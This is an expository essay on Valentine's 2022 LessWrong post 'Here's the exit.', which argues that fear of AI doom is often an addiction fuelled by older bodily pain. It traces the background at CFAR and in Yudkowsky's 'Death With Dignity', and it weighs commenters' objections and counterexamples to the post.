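# Valentine's "Here's the exit" and the Fear of AI Doom

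## Who is Valentine, and what was the mood on LessWrong in 2022?

"Here's the exit." is an essay about the fear that artificial intelligence (AI) will end the world. Michael Smith, who writes under the name Valentine, published it on the forum LessWrong on November 21, 2022. He argued that this fear gets its strength from an older pain in the body, and that people can stop being driven by it without first deciding whether AI is safe. He had helped build the community he was writing for. Earlier that year, its best-known member had told it that humanity would almost certainly lose to AI.

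LessWrong is a public forum on reasoning and the risks of advanced AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and AI researcher, founded it in 2009. Its regulars, who often call themselves rationalists, try to match their beliefs to the evidence and to catch their own biases. Many also take seriously the prospect of AI doom, in which advanced AI kills or permanently disempowers humanity. Their worry starts from the alignment problem, which is how to get an AI system to pursue goals that people would endorse. They expect that if companies build systems far more capable than people before anyone solves this problem, those systems will act on goals that leave no room for humans.

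The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) is a nonprofit that teaches reasoning skills in workshops. By its own count, it ran about 60 of them between 2012 and early 2020, each four and a half days long. In *What's going on at CFAR?*, co-founder Anna Salamon (2025) wrote that she had also wanted to give people working on AI risk a community where they would feel less alienated. A large majority of the donations in those years came from donors worried about AI, who gave because they thought CFAR would help, chiefly by recruiting for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the research organization that Yudkowsky founded.

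### From CFAR to "purifying" the mind

Valentine co-founded CFAR in 2012 and taught there as a senior instructor. In an earlier version of his LessWrong profile, he wrote that he had by then been "actively trying to save the world for about a decade". He left CFAR in 2018 to "seriously purify" his mind and being. He wrote that in 2020 he realized he had been using fear of the end of the world "like an addictive drug", and he tried to quit cold turkey. "Here's the exit." generalizes from that experience.

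He was not the only person at CFAR living with such fear. "I was scared about AI risk, all the time," Salamon wrote of the old workshops. "I was in an emergency." She rated guests by whether they might do AI safety research, donate or spread the culture, and she was too tired to take much interest in anyone else. Her account supports Valentine's claim that constant alarm existed at the center of this community and narrowed what people noticed. It doesn't support his explanation of the alarm, since Salamon traces hers to AI risk and not to anything older.

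CFAR's staff announced publicly around 2018 that Valentine would hold no staff or volunteer role but would remain welcome among the alumni. At the end of 2025 Salamon wrote that CFAR was considering bringing him back to teach. She and others had worked closely with him for two years at a spin-off organization, and she had found working with him "comfortable, wholesome, and generative". CFAR had just restarted its workshops after what *CFAR update, and New CFAR workshops* (2025) describes as about five years of hibernation.

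### "Kenshō" and the people who could not look up

Almost five years before "Here's the exit.", Valentine tried to tell LessWrong that its habits of thought kept its members from seeing something. In *Kenshō*, posted in January 2018, he reported that he had "experienced enlightenment" the previous September. The title comes from Zen Buddhism, where a kenshō is a moment of understanding that makes the path clear without completing it. He fell over laughing and more or less kept laughing for two days, because what he saw seemed so obvious. He then spent four months failing to explain it to anyone who had not had the same experience.

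He illustrates that failure with a parable about a world where people have forgotten how to look up from their phones. They steer by maps and the camera, and they talk only by text. One day you look up and excitedly text a friend, Alex, to do the same. Alex sends back a photo of the phone. Told to try again, Alex types "looks up", then scrolls to the top of the chat and reports that there is nothing above it. Alex is cooperating throughout, but every instruction arrives on the screen, and Alex has no concept of anything off the screen that it could refer to.

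Valentine called the missing skill "Looking", by which he meant attending to experience directly, before interpreting it. He warned that readers would almost certainly misunderstand the word, because they would match it to something they already knew and stop there. Believing they understood would then keep them from actually understanding. He thought rationalists were especially prone to this, because someone who interprets everything through probability theory or decision theory is always interpreting, however good those tools are.

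He had also tried to convey the insight more plainly by telling people that everything is fundamentally okay, even in the worst case: "Obliteration of humanity would be tragic, but the universe will go on". Many listeners took him to mean that nothing matters and all outcomes are equally good. Others thought he was promising that an enlightened person feels good whatever happens. He rejected both readings. He wrote that "It's okay" was an instruction, like "look up", and that anyone who assessed it as a claim was still staring at the phone.

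Readers noticed that this was hard to argue with. By early 2025 the post had a score of only 73 but 299 comments, more than any other post Valentine had written. One early commenter said that many people had offered him supposed fundamental truths without having much to show for them, and asked what Valentine could now do better. He said it would be interesting evidence if Valentine produced a series of recognizably useful insights on some other subject and later credited them to the experience.

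Valentine replied that he was not urging anyone to seek a kenshō, but he listed the benefits he saw in his own. He could cut through confusion far more easily. He could track his own subconscious strategies, some of which had hurt people, and this had let him mend a relationship he had damaged. He could work at a high level for 36 hours or more when he needed to, though he thought it unkind to his body. He was revising CFAR's teaching material and had correctly predicted which participants the new version would affect most. He also found it much easier to support people in distress, partly because he was "basically not suffering".

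Another commenter compared Valentine to a baker who announces a new technique and a wonderful cake made with it, then declines to serve the cake. The benefits he listed were vague, and readers had only his word for them. The commenter suggested starting with testimony from a variety of credible third parties. A defender replied that the comparison was unfair because everyone can recognize a cake, but a person who has never looked up can't recognize a picture of someone doing it. This is true of the insight itself but less convincing for the benefits, because outsiders can observe things like mended relationships and better workshops.

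### A plainer account, and a late admission

Kaj Sotala, a LessWrong writer with several years of meditation practice, thought the subject could be explained without mystery. In *My attempt to explain Looking, insight meditation, and enlightenment in non-mysterious terms* (March 2018), he explained it using "cognitive fusion", a term from a form of psychotherapy. A person is fused with a thought when its content feels like a fact about the world rather than something the mind has produced. For example, an angry man may take "this is all her fault" as a fact without noticing that it is a thought he is having.

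On Sotala's account, Looking means noticing the earlier steps by which the mind arrives at such a fact. He gave the example of catching himself thinking that he could not be happy. When he paid closer attention, he noticed that just before the thought, he had pictured a happy person as a young, cheerful, outgoing girl. His mind had compared him with her and drawn the conclusion. Once he noticed the image, he could see that it was far too narrow and fix the problem.

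Sotala also explained why being told to look up does so little. Suppose a man is nervous before a date because it matters so much to him, and he knows he would do better if he stopped thinking about that. He wants to stop because the date matters, so each attempt to drop the thought reinforces it. His motive for letting go has to come from somewhere else. Sotala saw the same problem with pain. He thought that flinching from pain is what turns it into suffering, but a person who tries to accept pain in order to get rid of it is still flinching from it.

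Sotala noted, though, that fusion can be useful. Someone who sees a car speeding toward them should jump out of the way without pausing to reflect that danger is a mental construct. Anyone who applies these ideas to AI has to determine whether AI is more like the car or the date, and they can't do that by examining their own mind.

Valentine liked Sotala's account, though he thought it left things out. A commenter on it raised what seems to me the most serious worry about the approach. When people reason explicitly, others can point out their mistakes. But if Looking gave someone a wrong answer, together with unjustified certainty and a habit of discounting explicit reasoning, that person might have no way to correct the mistake.

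In July 2023 another user asked whether meditation had damaged the ability of people like Valentine to make themselves understood. Valentine conceded that he had taught his insight badly, but not that it was wrong. He said it had been "too new" when he wrote about it, only four months after having it. He saw conveying an insight as a separate skill from having one. An expert has to reconstruct how things look to a beginner, and he had done almost none of that work. He also no longer liked the word "Looking".

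The demand for evidence came up again in the same exchange, and this time Valentine asked what would satisfy it. He asked how anyone could prove the value of falling in love to someone who doubted that people fall in love. His critic had a good answer. People in many cultures and periods describe the feeling in similar terms, observers describe similar changes in behavior, and the two kinds of report agree. The critic then invited Valentine to try the same exercise with paranoid delusion, but Valentine suspected one-upmanship and didn't take it up. That is a pity, because a deluded person also feels that he sees what others cannot.

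"Kenshō" and "Here's the exit." share this difficulty. In both, Valentine warns readers that they may misunderstand him because of the state he is describing, which is constant interpretation in the first and constant fear in the second. Such a warning can be correct, as it is for Alex, who really is looking at a phone. But it lets the writer treat an objection as a symptom, so he can't tell a reader who disagrees for good reasons from one who is stuck.

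Valentine's timeline is another reason for caution. He had the experience in September 2017, and a few months later he was telling LessWrong that he could track his subconscious strategies. But he did not recognize until 2020, more than two years after learning to Look, that he had been using fear of the end of the world like a drug, a habit he would later consider central. Perhaps the skill takes years to reach the deepest habits; Sotala compared it to the slow treatment of a phobia, with setbacks. Even so, Valentine's feeling of seeing clearly in 2018 was a poor guide to how much he had seen.

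### April 2022: "Death With Dignity"

On April 1, 2022, Yudkowsky posted "MIRI announces new 'Death With Dignity' strategy" on LessWrong. He wrote that humanity was obviously not going to solve the alignment problem, or even try very hard. Since survival was out of reach, he argued, people should aim to help humanity die with slightly more dignity. He assessed the field almost name by name, writing that MIRI had failed, that other researchers' schemes had no chance, and that if someone detected a warning sign inside a dangerous system, the company's managers would carry on regardless.

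Yudkowsky measured "dignity" in humanity's log odds of survival, which is the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability of survival. With logarithms to base 2, each doubling of the odds adds one unit, or bit. Going from a 50 percent chance to 67 percent adds one bit, and so does going from 0.01 percent to 0.02 percent, although the second change disappears when rounded to whole percentages. Yudkowsky thought that people who looked only at the probability would lose heart, and that counting bits would give them something they could still achieve.

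He was in effect telling people to keep working. He criticized those who assume that a favorite scheme will succeed because otherwise all is lost. He wrote that people who do this once keep doing it, and soon they are living in a world that does not exist. He also didn't want anyone to abandon their ethics for a desperate plan or run through the streets wailing, and he said that those who must have a breakdown should have it in private or with a trusted friend. He added that he had burned himself out to some degree in earlier years, when the odds looked better, and was now trying a little less hard.

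Because the post was dated April Fool's Day, some readers could not tell whether Yudkowsky had described his real beliefs, or whether MIRI had adopted a new policy. At the end of the post, an imagined questioner asks whether it is all an April Fool's joke, and Yudkowsky answers "Why, of course!" before telling the questioner to work out what is true. A colleague at MIRI cleared up most of the confusion in a comment that Yudkowsky endorsed, explaining that only the title and that answer were jokes. Yudkowsky really was that pessimistic, but MIRI had not given up, and its researchers did not all share his view. In a survey the colleague had run a year earlier, the five MIRI researchers who replied had put the chance of catastrophe at 66, 70, 70, 96 and 98 percent.

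The post drew more than 500 comments, and readers reacted to it very differently. One wrote that it had brought him to tears and asked for guidance on mental health, guessing that such thoughts badly hurt 10 to 40 percent of AI researchers. Another reported feeling as if they were "going crazy" on seeing how many people had voted for it. But a third said the post had finally convinced him to work on alignment, since he could no longer leave it to the experts, and a fourth said much the same. One commenter was relieved not to have to believe in success anymore, and compared it to falling out of an illusion and finding one's feet on the ground. Because these people chose to comment, their remarks don't show which reaction was common, but they do suggest that bleak news about AI has no single, predictable effect.

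Jeffrey Ladish (2022), in *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, accepted Yudkowsky's grim premises for the sake of argument but objected to his attitude. He took his alternative from the card game Magic: The Gathering. A player who is far behind gains little by limiting the damage, and does better to work out which unlikely draws, or "outs", could still win the game and play as if one of them may come. Ladish thought this was Yudkowsky's strategy under a better name. "Dying with dignity" made him think of a terminally ill patient, peaceful and no longer fighting, whereas a player looking for outs is alert and wants to win. He also reported that a leading alignment researcher had told him that Yudkowsky's constant talk of failing plans had hurt the researcher's motivation.

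The replies to Ladish were friendly, but not all the commenters were persuaded. One noted that nobody can list the outs for AI the way a card player can. People who think they have found the only remaining chance may take terrible risks for it, and it is much easier to devise a plan that does great damage than one that solves the problem. Another commenter pictured a hundred people each playing to their own outs and getting in one another's way. Ladish was very confident only that "dying with dignity" was bad for him. He did not know whether his own phrase would suit other people.

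Yudkowsky and Ladish were looking for a frame of mind that would let frightened people keep working, and neither asked whether the fear was really about AI.

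## What does "Here's the exit" say about the fear of AI doom?

Valentine posted "Here's the exit." on November 21, 2022, almost eight months after "Death With Dignity". He wrote it for people who were frightened of AI doom and badly wanted relief, and he told everyone else they were welcome to carry on. He was motivated by his own worst time among rationalists, in 2015 and 2016, when he was teaching at CFAR. He didn't know how to stop, and he would have loved for someone to show him a way out. By his account, he more or less had to break down before he could stop, and he came close to severe depression and suicide. In 2022 he saw the talk of AI on LessWrong becoming more frequent and more hopeless, and he guessed that some readers were now where he had been. The post has a score of 119 and 180 comments.

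He wants to help them leave what he calls "the game", the shared habit of running on fear about AI while believing that one is only facing facts. The word confused some readers because people on LessWrong usually associate it with game theory, the mathematical study of strategic choices. Valentine explained in the comments that he meant something like a virtual-reality game, where part of the play is forgetting that you ever plugged in.

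### How worry about AI becomes a habit

In Valentine's account, a person has a sensation in the body that they find intolerable, usually an old pain or fear. They can't make it go away, so they look for a distraction. He thinks many people on LessWrong distract themselves by thinking intensely about AI, such as by modeling the situation, comparing strategies, and working out who is likely to build what. This brings some relief but doesn't address the cause, so the sensation returns and they go back to thinking about AI. After enough repetitions, they do this automatically. Because they are already thinking about AI whenever a little of the pain gets through, they come to believe the pain is about AI.

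Valentine came closest to explaining how a frightening thought could relieve fear when a commenter asked why people in the game don't resent the companies building AI. He said that they often do, then described alcoholics who seek out upsetting people and situations because they know how to control that kind of upset with a drink, and would rather have it than wait for pain they can't control. Similarly, someone might prefer a fear that comes with arguments, forecasts and things to do over one with no evident object.

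Valentine means the comparison with addiction literally. He defines an addiction as a way of bearing an intolerable sensation without dealing with its cause, and says it becomes destructive when the person has to keep running faster to stay in the same place. One commenter doubted that addiction needs an intolerable sensation, since about a billion people are addicted to caffeine, apparently just because they drink coffee regularly. Valentine replied that tiredness becomes intolerable when people give it a meaning, such as "I won't be productive". He had gone through caffeine withdrawal several times, letting himself feel tired and low, and no longer felt any pull to stay addicted. The commenter answered that "unpleasant" would be a better word, and he was right. The change matters because everyone avoids unpleasant feelings, often by doing something useful, so thinking about AI isn't an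 addiction just because it distracts a person from one. It would also have to crowd out other things and be hard to stop, as it was for Valentine.

The energy for all this comes from the fight-or-flight response, which prepares the body for immediate danger. Adrenaline speeds up the heart and breathing and sends more blood to the muscles. Valentine describes two built-in ways of responding to that energy, activation and collapse, and he had experienced both. When he was activated, everything felt epic, and even how CFAR dealt with garbage at its workshops seemed to affect whether humanity would survive. At other times he collapsed into despair and wondered whether he was even relevant. He also mentions a third response, a way of holding oneself steady, which people have to develop after birth.

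### How the alarm spreads

This could happen to someone living alone, but Valentine thinks it also passes between people, because frightened people alarm the bodies of those they deal with, who then alarm others. He explains which thoughts prevail using the concept of a meme, an idea or habit that spreads from person to person. Memes that spread well become common whether or not they are true or good for anyone. If people are more likely to read, answer and repeat a post that makes their hearts race, a forum can fill with the most gripping versions of its members' worries without anyone intending it.

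Valentine goes further and describes such thoughts as programs that evolve "something like survival and reproductive instincts". Expecting many readers to balk at treating ideas as living things, he also offers a plainer version, in which the body's fight-or-flight system powers a game called "OMG AI risk is real!!!" The thoughts could be true in either version. He says that two standard arguments for worrying about AI might be perfectly correct. One is that competition pushes companies to cut corners, and the other is that an AI could be extremely intelligent and still have almost any goal. He argues that people may repeat even a correct argument mainly because it grips them.

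A commenter who was otherwise torn about the post had seen something like this among his friends. They proclaimed the end of the world every time a new model came out, and had begun to compete over who was most worried. They took greater worry as a sign of being smarter and better at spotting threats, and their claims grew until somebody was predicting the end within a month. This is one person's impression of his own circle, but it suggests that people could be drawn into alarm by ordinary concern for status, without any old pain behind it.

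Valentine also observes that the game runs best when the problem always seems just barely solvable and the setbacks keep coming. That may be so, but work on any hard problem looks like this to the people doing it, as the search for cancer treatments did for long stretches. The pattern can't show whether a community is keeping itself excited or working on something difficult.

Valentine thought Yudkowsky had raised the intensity when he "rang the doom bell", making the game even more awesome. He praised Yudkowsky's "incredible mastery in how he weaves terror and insight together", but doubted that Yudkowsky had consciously intended the effect. He added that he wasn't dismissing what Yudkowsky had said, though he disagreed with him about strategy. Even so, this is a strange way to respond to a forecast. Yudkowsky had told people what he thought their chances were, and Valentine addressed how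 the news affected their bodies. Bad news can be both accurate and overwhelming, so his description would fit a correct forecast just as well as a mistaken one.

Valentine gave FTX as an example of what happens when many people's fears become entangled. The cryptocurrency exchange had gone bankrupt ten days earlier, and its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been a major funder of work on AI risk. Valentine wrote that it was "totally" a case of trauma knotting up until large groups of people create something awful together, but he offered no details to support this. A jury later convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud, which explains customers' anger about their missing money without a theory of shared trauma.

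### The timescale test

Valentine gives readers a way to check whether their alarm fits the facts. If your body's emergency systems are running in response to some issue, but your survival doesn't depend on what you do within minutes, he writes, "you are not perceiving reality accurately."

The reasoning is that the fight-or-flight response helps a person jump out of the way of a car, but doesn't help anyone judge a research proposal or decide whether to change careers, and it gets in the way of sleep. The test therefore depends on the state of the body and the time left to act, not on the probability of disaster. Someone who is 95 percent sure that AI will kill everyone within five years fails the test if her heart is pounding about it tonight, but passes if she is calm.

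One commenter wrote what he called a boring version of the post. He explained that the emotional part of the brain doesn't grasp that some problems have no immediate physical solution, so it keeps preparing the body to fight, run or freeze. He still thought doom was likely, but he advised calming down because "you are probably going to die, but it is not going to happen immediately."

But it's unclear whose perception Valentine thinks is inaccurate, and of what. If he means that the body reacts to a slow danger as if it were a fast one, the test is sensible, though readers soon came up with emergencies that last for hours or days. If he means that the person is mistaken about AI, the conclusion doesn't follow, since she can be right about the danger even if her body reacts as if it were more immediate than it is. His wording encourages the second reading, because he writes that anyone terrified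 by the end of the world must be living in "a kind of mental illusion". When a critic objected that he was treating fear as an illusion, Valentine replied that he had never meant that, and that the fear is real and fuels the illusion.

### What he tells frightened readers to do

Valentine calls the way out "getting sober," which means no longer using thought about AI as a distraction and instead feeling the underlying fear in the body. One reader worried that sobriety might just mean drifting back to the ordinary view that nothing very strange will ever happen. Valentine said it didn't. He meant getting off one particular drug long enough to stop craving it, after which the mind could again be useful for thinking about frightening things.

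Valentine's method is to pause when you notice thoughts about AI and feel what is going on in your body. You notice that you are looking at a screen, that you have feet and that you are breathing. You breathe for a few seconds, then return to what you were doing. You repeat this in small doses, kindly, without forcing yourself to face the whole fear at once. Some people go blank when they first look inward, and others feel worse for a time, which Valentine regards as withdrawal. He had tried to quit cold turkey in 2020, but he advised his readers to go slowly because this drug comes from inside their own heads and they can't throw it away.

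Suppose a programmer reads after dinner that a company has released an AI model that can do a week of her work in an hour. Her stomach tightens. She opens LessWrong to find out how bad it is, reads the comments, moves up her estimate of when AI will be able to do everything she can, and starts a message to a friend about quitting her job to work on safety. By one in the morning she has a plan and feels a little better. When she wakes up, her stomach is tight again and the plan looks hopeless, so she reaches for her phone to see what else has happened.

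If she follows Valentine's advice, she notices the thought "How long do we have?" and doesn't pursue it. She feels the chair under her and her clenched jaw, and stays with that for a breath. Then she goes on reading, or washes the dishes. When the thought comes back a few minutes later, she does the same thing. She doesn't argue with it or decide that the new model is harmless. Over time, Valentine expects, she will find the sensation bearable and feel less drawn to reading late at night. She may also discover what she was afraid of before she heard of AI. She can then look at the announcement again and ask whether it gives her anything to do.

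If the exercise makes the programmer feel better, she has learned that attending to her body calms her, but not where the alarm came from. Slowing down and breathing could help just as much if her fear had been about AI all along. If she never finds an older fear, Valentine can still explain it, since he says minds entrained to this kind of distraction will often hide its power source from their owners. So whether or not the exercise helps her, the result can hardly count against his theory of the cause.

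The advice improves on Valentine's earlier attempt to teach Looking, which relied mostly on parables, by giving steps that a beginner can follow in a few seconds. For further help he recommends Irene Lyon, who teaches people to work with trauma through the nervous system and has free videos on YouTube. He groups her with Gabor Maté, a physician who writes about trauma and addiction, and Peter Levine, who developed a body-based trauma therapy called Somatic Experiencing. He also invites readers who can't get on with Lyon to write to him. One commenter found this meager after such a bold title, and compared it to texting an alcoholic friend a link to the Alcoholics Anonymous homepage. Another suggested exercise, admitting that it is also a distraction, but thought it helps by using up the stress chemicals and leaving the body too tired to make more for a while.

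### Four claims, and what they do to a reader's beliefs

Valentine moves quickly between claims that differ a good deal in strength. A reader could accept the first of these and reject the rest:

1. Bodily alarm doesn't suit a slow danger.
2. The fear comes from something other than AI.
3. LessWrong as a community isn't really about solving AI risk.
4. Nobody can help with AI risk until they are sober.

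Valentine writes that he is not denying that AI risk is real, and later that there is "a real thing" and something to do about it. He also remarks that a reader's need to know whether the risk is real comes from the addiction. If he is right, people should be able to agree with him completely without changing their beliefs about AI. This is much more true of some of his claims than of others.

The point about bodily alarm gives no reason to change beliefs, as the timescale test shows. The claim about the source of the fear mostly doesn't either, because where a feeling comes from doesn't settle whether the danger is real. A man who fears dogs because one bit him as a child may still be facing a dangerous dog. But people sometimes use their own dread as evidence. If the programmer expects catastrophe partly because it feels overwhelmingly likely, and she learns that the feeling is much older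 than her interest in AI, she should become less confident. If she relied only on arguments, learning this gives her no reason to change her mind.

Some readers' experience supports the idea that people can attach an older fear to whatever catastrophe is at hand. One commenter knew two people who were consumed by fear for the environment, and he thought it hid an anxiety disorder that they therefore never treated. Another had spent his teens and twenties dreading nuclear war and environmental collapse, long before he had any reason to take AI seriously. He eventually traced this dread to not wanting to die. His case only partly fits Valentine's claim, because although his fear was older than AI, death is exactly what AI doom would bring. For someone like him, thinking about AI may be more another way of facing the real fear than a distraction from it.

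If Valentine is right that LessWrong favors thoughts that keep people alarmed, the amount of alarm there is poor evidence of danger. Suppose a reader starts out thinking there is a 50 percent chance that advanced AI would be catastrophic, then finds the forum full of frightening arguments. If she would be three times as likely to find them there in a world where the danger is real, she should move to 75 percent. If the forum would be equally full of them in either world, she should stay at 50. She can still judge each argument on its merits, but she can't easily check which counterarguments never reached her, or how much the people around her shaped her sense of what is plausible. That gives her reason to be less sure, but not to conclude that AI is safe.

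Valentine wants the frightened reader to get sober first. He tells her that she is "almost certainly not in a position to see the real thing clearly", and that acting from this state will make matters worse. In the comments he clarified that a person needn't heal every old wound, but must either dissolve the one that drives the game or learn to notice it in real time and reliably stop it from taking over. That is milder than the post's "Tortured mortals need not apply", but it still casts doubt on her judgment about AI, including her belief, formed before she got sober, that AI is dangerous.

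In one passage Valentine comes close to explaining the belief in AI doom away. He tells readers that AI in particular looks so threatening to them because they are smart and are projecting their "inner hell" onto the world. He says their own minds have built structures that run out of control and could kill them, which he finds "stunningly analogous" to an AI doing the same. If that is why AI looks dangerous to someone, the impression comes from her own mind, and her belief needs some other support. Valentine can't offer this explanation and also assure her that her beliefs about AI may stay exactly as they were.

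The same doubt applies to the post. A reader who is too frightened to judge AI is presumably too frightened to judge a theory about why she is frightened, especially one that promises relief. Valentine partially answered this when he told a critic that he didn't care whether people accepted his way of seeing things, and that he was happy to show it to anyone who wanted to try it on. This is reasonable for the exercise, which she can try without trusting his judgment or her own. But paying attention to her feet won't tell her whether he is right about what LessWrong is really for.

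She can calm down first and then look at the arguments again, without assuming what she will conclude. One commenter said Valentine's description matched how they used to operate and thought the post would have been tremendously good advice for them at the time, but they still believed that AI might kill everyone.

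## Does the post dismiss a real danger?

"Here's the exit." drew a lot of argument for a post with a modest score. It had 119 points and 180 comments, while "Slack matters more than any outcome", which Valentine posted less than six weeks later, had 164 points but only 56 comments. Readers also write reviews when LessWrong looks back at older posts, and Valentine's page listed five for "Here's the exit." by May 2025. A score is upvotes minus downvotes, so 119 points could reflect mild approval or a fierce split, and the comments suggest a split. Some readers recognized themselves in the post and others didn't. A good many accepted the main insight but disliked how Valentine had delivered it.

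Readers who recognized themselves in the post were often very grateful. One wished they'd had it in 2018, when they were "spiraling really badly", and thought only luck had got them out. Another had spent a lot of time ruminating about AI strategy as an escape, and said learning to stop was a key step toward making progress on the problem. A third had suffered serious clinical distress that centered on ideas from the forum. They didn't blame the community for it, but thought such ideas could tip someone already in agony into a psychotic breakdown.

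One commenter set up a poll asking whether readers' own experience resonated with what Valentine was describing. Each answer was a separate comment, and people voted by marking agreement. The poll can show that some readers have had the experience, but not how common it is on LessWrong, because the voters had opened a post about dread, read as far as the comments and cared enough to respond. Contented people had less reason to do so, and the most upset may have closed the page. The poll also can't test Valentine's theory of the cause, since a reader can recognize the racing thoughts without having an older pain underneath them.

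### People who expect doom and feel calm

The commenter gjm thought it very plausible that pain unrelated to AI drives some people's terror about it. In gjm's view, a post that said so and helped readers find out whether this was true of them would have been very valuable. But Valentine made the claim about everyone who was terrified, and said that people stressed about AI were hallucinating. Several readers accused him of the typical mind fallacy, which is assuming that other people's minds work like one's own. One urged him to write "many people" or even "most people", which would not have weakened his message.

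Some commenters offered themselves as counterexamples. One said their inner experience wasn't like what the post described, "Not even a little", but they still believed that advanced AI would probably wipe out humanity. Another agreed, and said they had never been drawn to stories about saving the world. They much preferred building new things and exploring frontiers, and were disappointed that reality didn't match that preference. A third worried that they weren't frightened enough, which might mean they were lying to themselves about believing in the danger. When they pictured the catastrophe as a test, they felt a calm sadness.

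These people are evidence against Valentine's suggestion that AI looks so threatening because clever people project their "inner hell" onto the world. At least some people seem to believe AI is dangerous because of the arguments, and wish they didn't. They don't refute a claim about terrified people, who were Valentine's intended readers.

Valentine replied to one such critic that he wanted to show trapped people a way out and hadn't been trying to convey a rigorous model. He agreed that by LessWrong's standards it was correct to point out the shortcomings of his claims and tone, but for this piece, he wrote, "I truly do not care." Elsewhere in the comments he limited his account to "the person design I'm talking about", which is close to what gjm had asked for. Another user later said that this retreat from a claim to an invitation felt slightly like a bait-and-switch, though one made in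 complete good faith. That seems fair, because Valentine did more than offer a breathing exercise that people could decline. He also said that LessWrong isn't really about AI risk, which is a claim about everyone there that they are entitled to dispute.

### Other explanations for the distress

One commenter asked Valentine what distinguishes people in the game from people who aren't. Someone answered that those in the game at least included the people Anna Salamon had described almost three years earlier. In *Reality-Revealing and Reality-Masking Puzzles*, Salamon (2020) drew on conversations with "small hundreds" of people who were coming to take seriously the idea that AI might transform the world. She thought coming to take this idea seriously was often even more disruptive than losing a childhood religion.

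Some of them no longer knew whether it was okay to buy themselves a hot cocoa when the money could go to something important. Others went to the beach because rest was on their to-do list, and found they had forgotten how to enjoy their friends. People lost interest in mathematics or history unless it helped with AI. Some began to wonder whether honesty still mattered when the stakes were so high, or decided to let a random person at an AI organization judge what they should do with their lives.

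Salamon offered several reasons for this, none of which requires an older pain. The main one is that people's reasons for doing ordinary things are tied to their picture of the world. Someone who has just stopped believing in God may briefly be unsure why to get out of bed, even though atheists have good reasons to. People may also be reeling from the thought of their own death and everyone else's. She also partly blamed CFAR's own teaching. To help people think about strange possibilities, its workshops sometimes weakened habits that protect people from nonsense, such as trusting a feeling that an idea is off, or doing something just because it's part of their job.

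The best support for Valentine in that discussion comes from Kaj Sotala, who had tried to explain Looking in plain terms. In a comment on Salamon's essay, he said that he had experienced most of these disruptions too, and he traced them to strong feelings of guilt and worthlessness. The same feelings had appeared when suicidal friends clung to him for help. He would ask himself what right he had to rest when someone else was so much worse off, just as he did about AI. The disruptions cleared up more thoroughly once he addressed those feelings, and he suspected that without them he would have been disrupted less. Because he reacted the same way when AI wasn't involved, his case is better evidence for an older cause than if he had only recognized himself in the description.

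But Ben Pace, another commenter there, had a similar period at university and explained it differently. He would bring a list of 10 to 15 topics to meetings with people so they could choose the most useful one to discuss. On his 20th birthday he gave ten friends a half-hour presentation on his life plan. Much of his fear came from believing his career depended on good grades, and he relaxed when he realized he could get work he cared about without them. He thought the whole process had been worth it. So a change in someone's circumstances can sometimes relieve the pressure, even if they never look for an old wound.

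An anxiety disorder is another possibility. The commenter who knew two people consumed by fear for the environment thought the cause disguised one. A person who feels terrible although their life is going well might ordinarily talk to a friend or see a doctor. If they conclude instead that they feel terrible because humanity is destroying the world, they can think of themselves as unusually caring, and every alarming news story seems to confirm their conclusion. Valentine also describes distress getting attached to something large and distant, but this explanation doesn't require a buried pain or a community that spreads alarm, and it points toward ordinary treatment. Another reader suggested cognitive behavioral therapy, which helps people examine and change the thoughts that keep anxiety going.

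One commenter had despaired over death and the eventual end of the universe from the age of five, with no forum to encourage it. "There was no gamemaster," they wrote. They escaped the despair mostly by becoming able to choose not to think about these things, and later by thinking about them abstractly without feeling it, which is almost the reverse of what Valentine recommends.

### Fear for the people one loves

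Some readers thought the fear needed no special explanation. One asked whether they might just not want terrible things to happen to everyone. Another, who had voted strongly against the post, wanted only to do what they could to "keep the people I love from dying".

Valentine's post offers a partial answer. When the news reports something awful, such as a school shooting, some people are sad and others break down. Valentine says this difference comes mostly from the listeners and "what bits of hidden pain are ready to be activated". But a parent whose child goes to that school will also react far more strongly than a stranger, and hidden pain has little to do with it. People who expect AI to kill everyone are in a similar position, because they expect their own children to die. Love can explain their fear, but not why two parents with the same belief may feel so differently about it.

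If the fear is about AI, it should also ease when the outlook improves. There is a little evidence of this in the comments on Valentine's follow-up post, *Consider chilling out in 2028* (2025). A forecaster who had recently pushed back their estimate of when very advanced AI would arrive said it had been "really nice, psychologically". Another commenter tended to grow calmer until an announcement from OpenAI made them check whether they had been too optimistic. Valentine could reply that a recovering alcoholic also does better when nobody puts a drink in front of them. But both commenters describe stress that follows the news, as one would expect if they were worried about AI.

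But caring about a danger doesn't make constant distress useful. One reader of the original post said they would rather go insane than slightly increase the risk of human extinction. Someone replied that this trades sanity for a *perceived* reduction in risk, and that a person who keeps making that trade gets worse at telling which reductions are real. This is a good reason to protect one's sanity even if the fear comes entirely from love.

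### The locked room

One reviewer said the timescale test was the part they most wished they had read a year earlier. Another reader gave a counterexample to the idea that bodily alarm is a mistake unless minutes matter. In it, a person locked in a room will die of thirst in a few days unless they find the five-digit code that opens the door. Trying all 100,000 codes at one second each would take about 27.8 hours. No single minute decides whether the person lives, but they still need to work quickly.

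How quickly you need to try the codes depends on the deadline. If you have exactly three days, trying one code per second leaves you 44 hours to spare, so you have time to sleep. At three seconds per code, you'd get through only 86,400 codes before you died, so you'd have about a 14 percent chance of never reaching the right one.

A defender of Valentine replied that the test is about a pounding heart and heightened senses, which prepare the body for an attacker with a spear or claws. The danger in the room is real, but that kind of readiness doesn't help the prisoner open a lock. The prisoner needs to be resolute and methodical, and panic makes this harder. The reply supports the advice but not Valentine's wording, since a panicking prisoner may still see the door, the lock and the deadline accurately.

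Shorter forecasts about AI don't change the test's result, because the test is stated in minutes. Someone who expects AI to overtake the best human experts a year from now still has more than half a million minutes, so she gets the same result as someone who expects it in 30 years.

A shorter forecast does make delay more harmful. With three days and one second per code, the prisoner can waste a minute and still try every code. With only one day, she can't try them all, and each wasted minute means 60 fewer attempts. She has good reason to start at once and skip everything else, but still no reason to panic. Likewise, someone who comes to expect advanced AI sooner might change their plans without needing to panic. The test would also give the same result if AI were harmless, so nobody can use it to dismiss the danger.

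### A theory with an answer for everyone

Another critic complained that the argument would work against anything anyone cares about. The critic said you could tell a Red Sox fan that he is addicted to suffering and his body wants him to stop, then dismiss any disagreement as a symptom of the addiction. Valentine had invited this objection by writing that a reader's need to know about "the real AI problem" came from the addiction. One of his supporters went further, exempting a single critic but saying that virtually all the other commenters who objected were playing the game. The supporter took this to justify the post's forceful tone.

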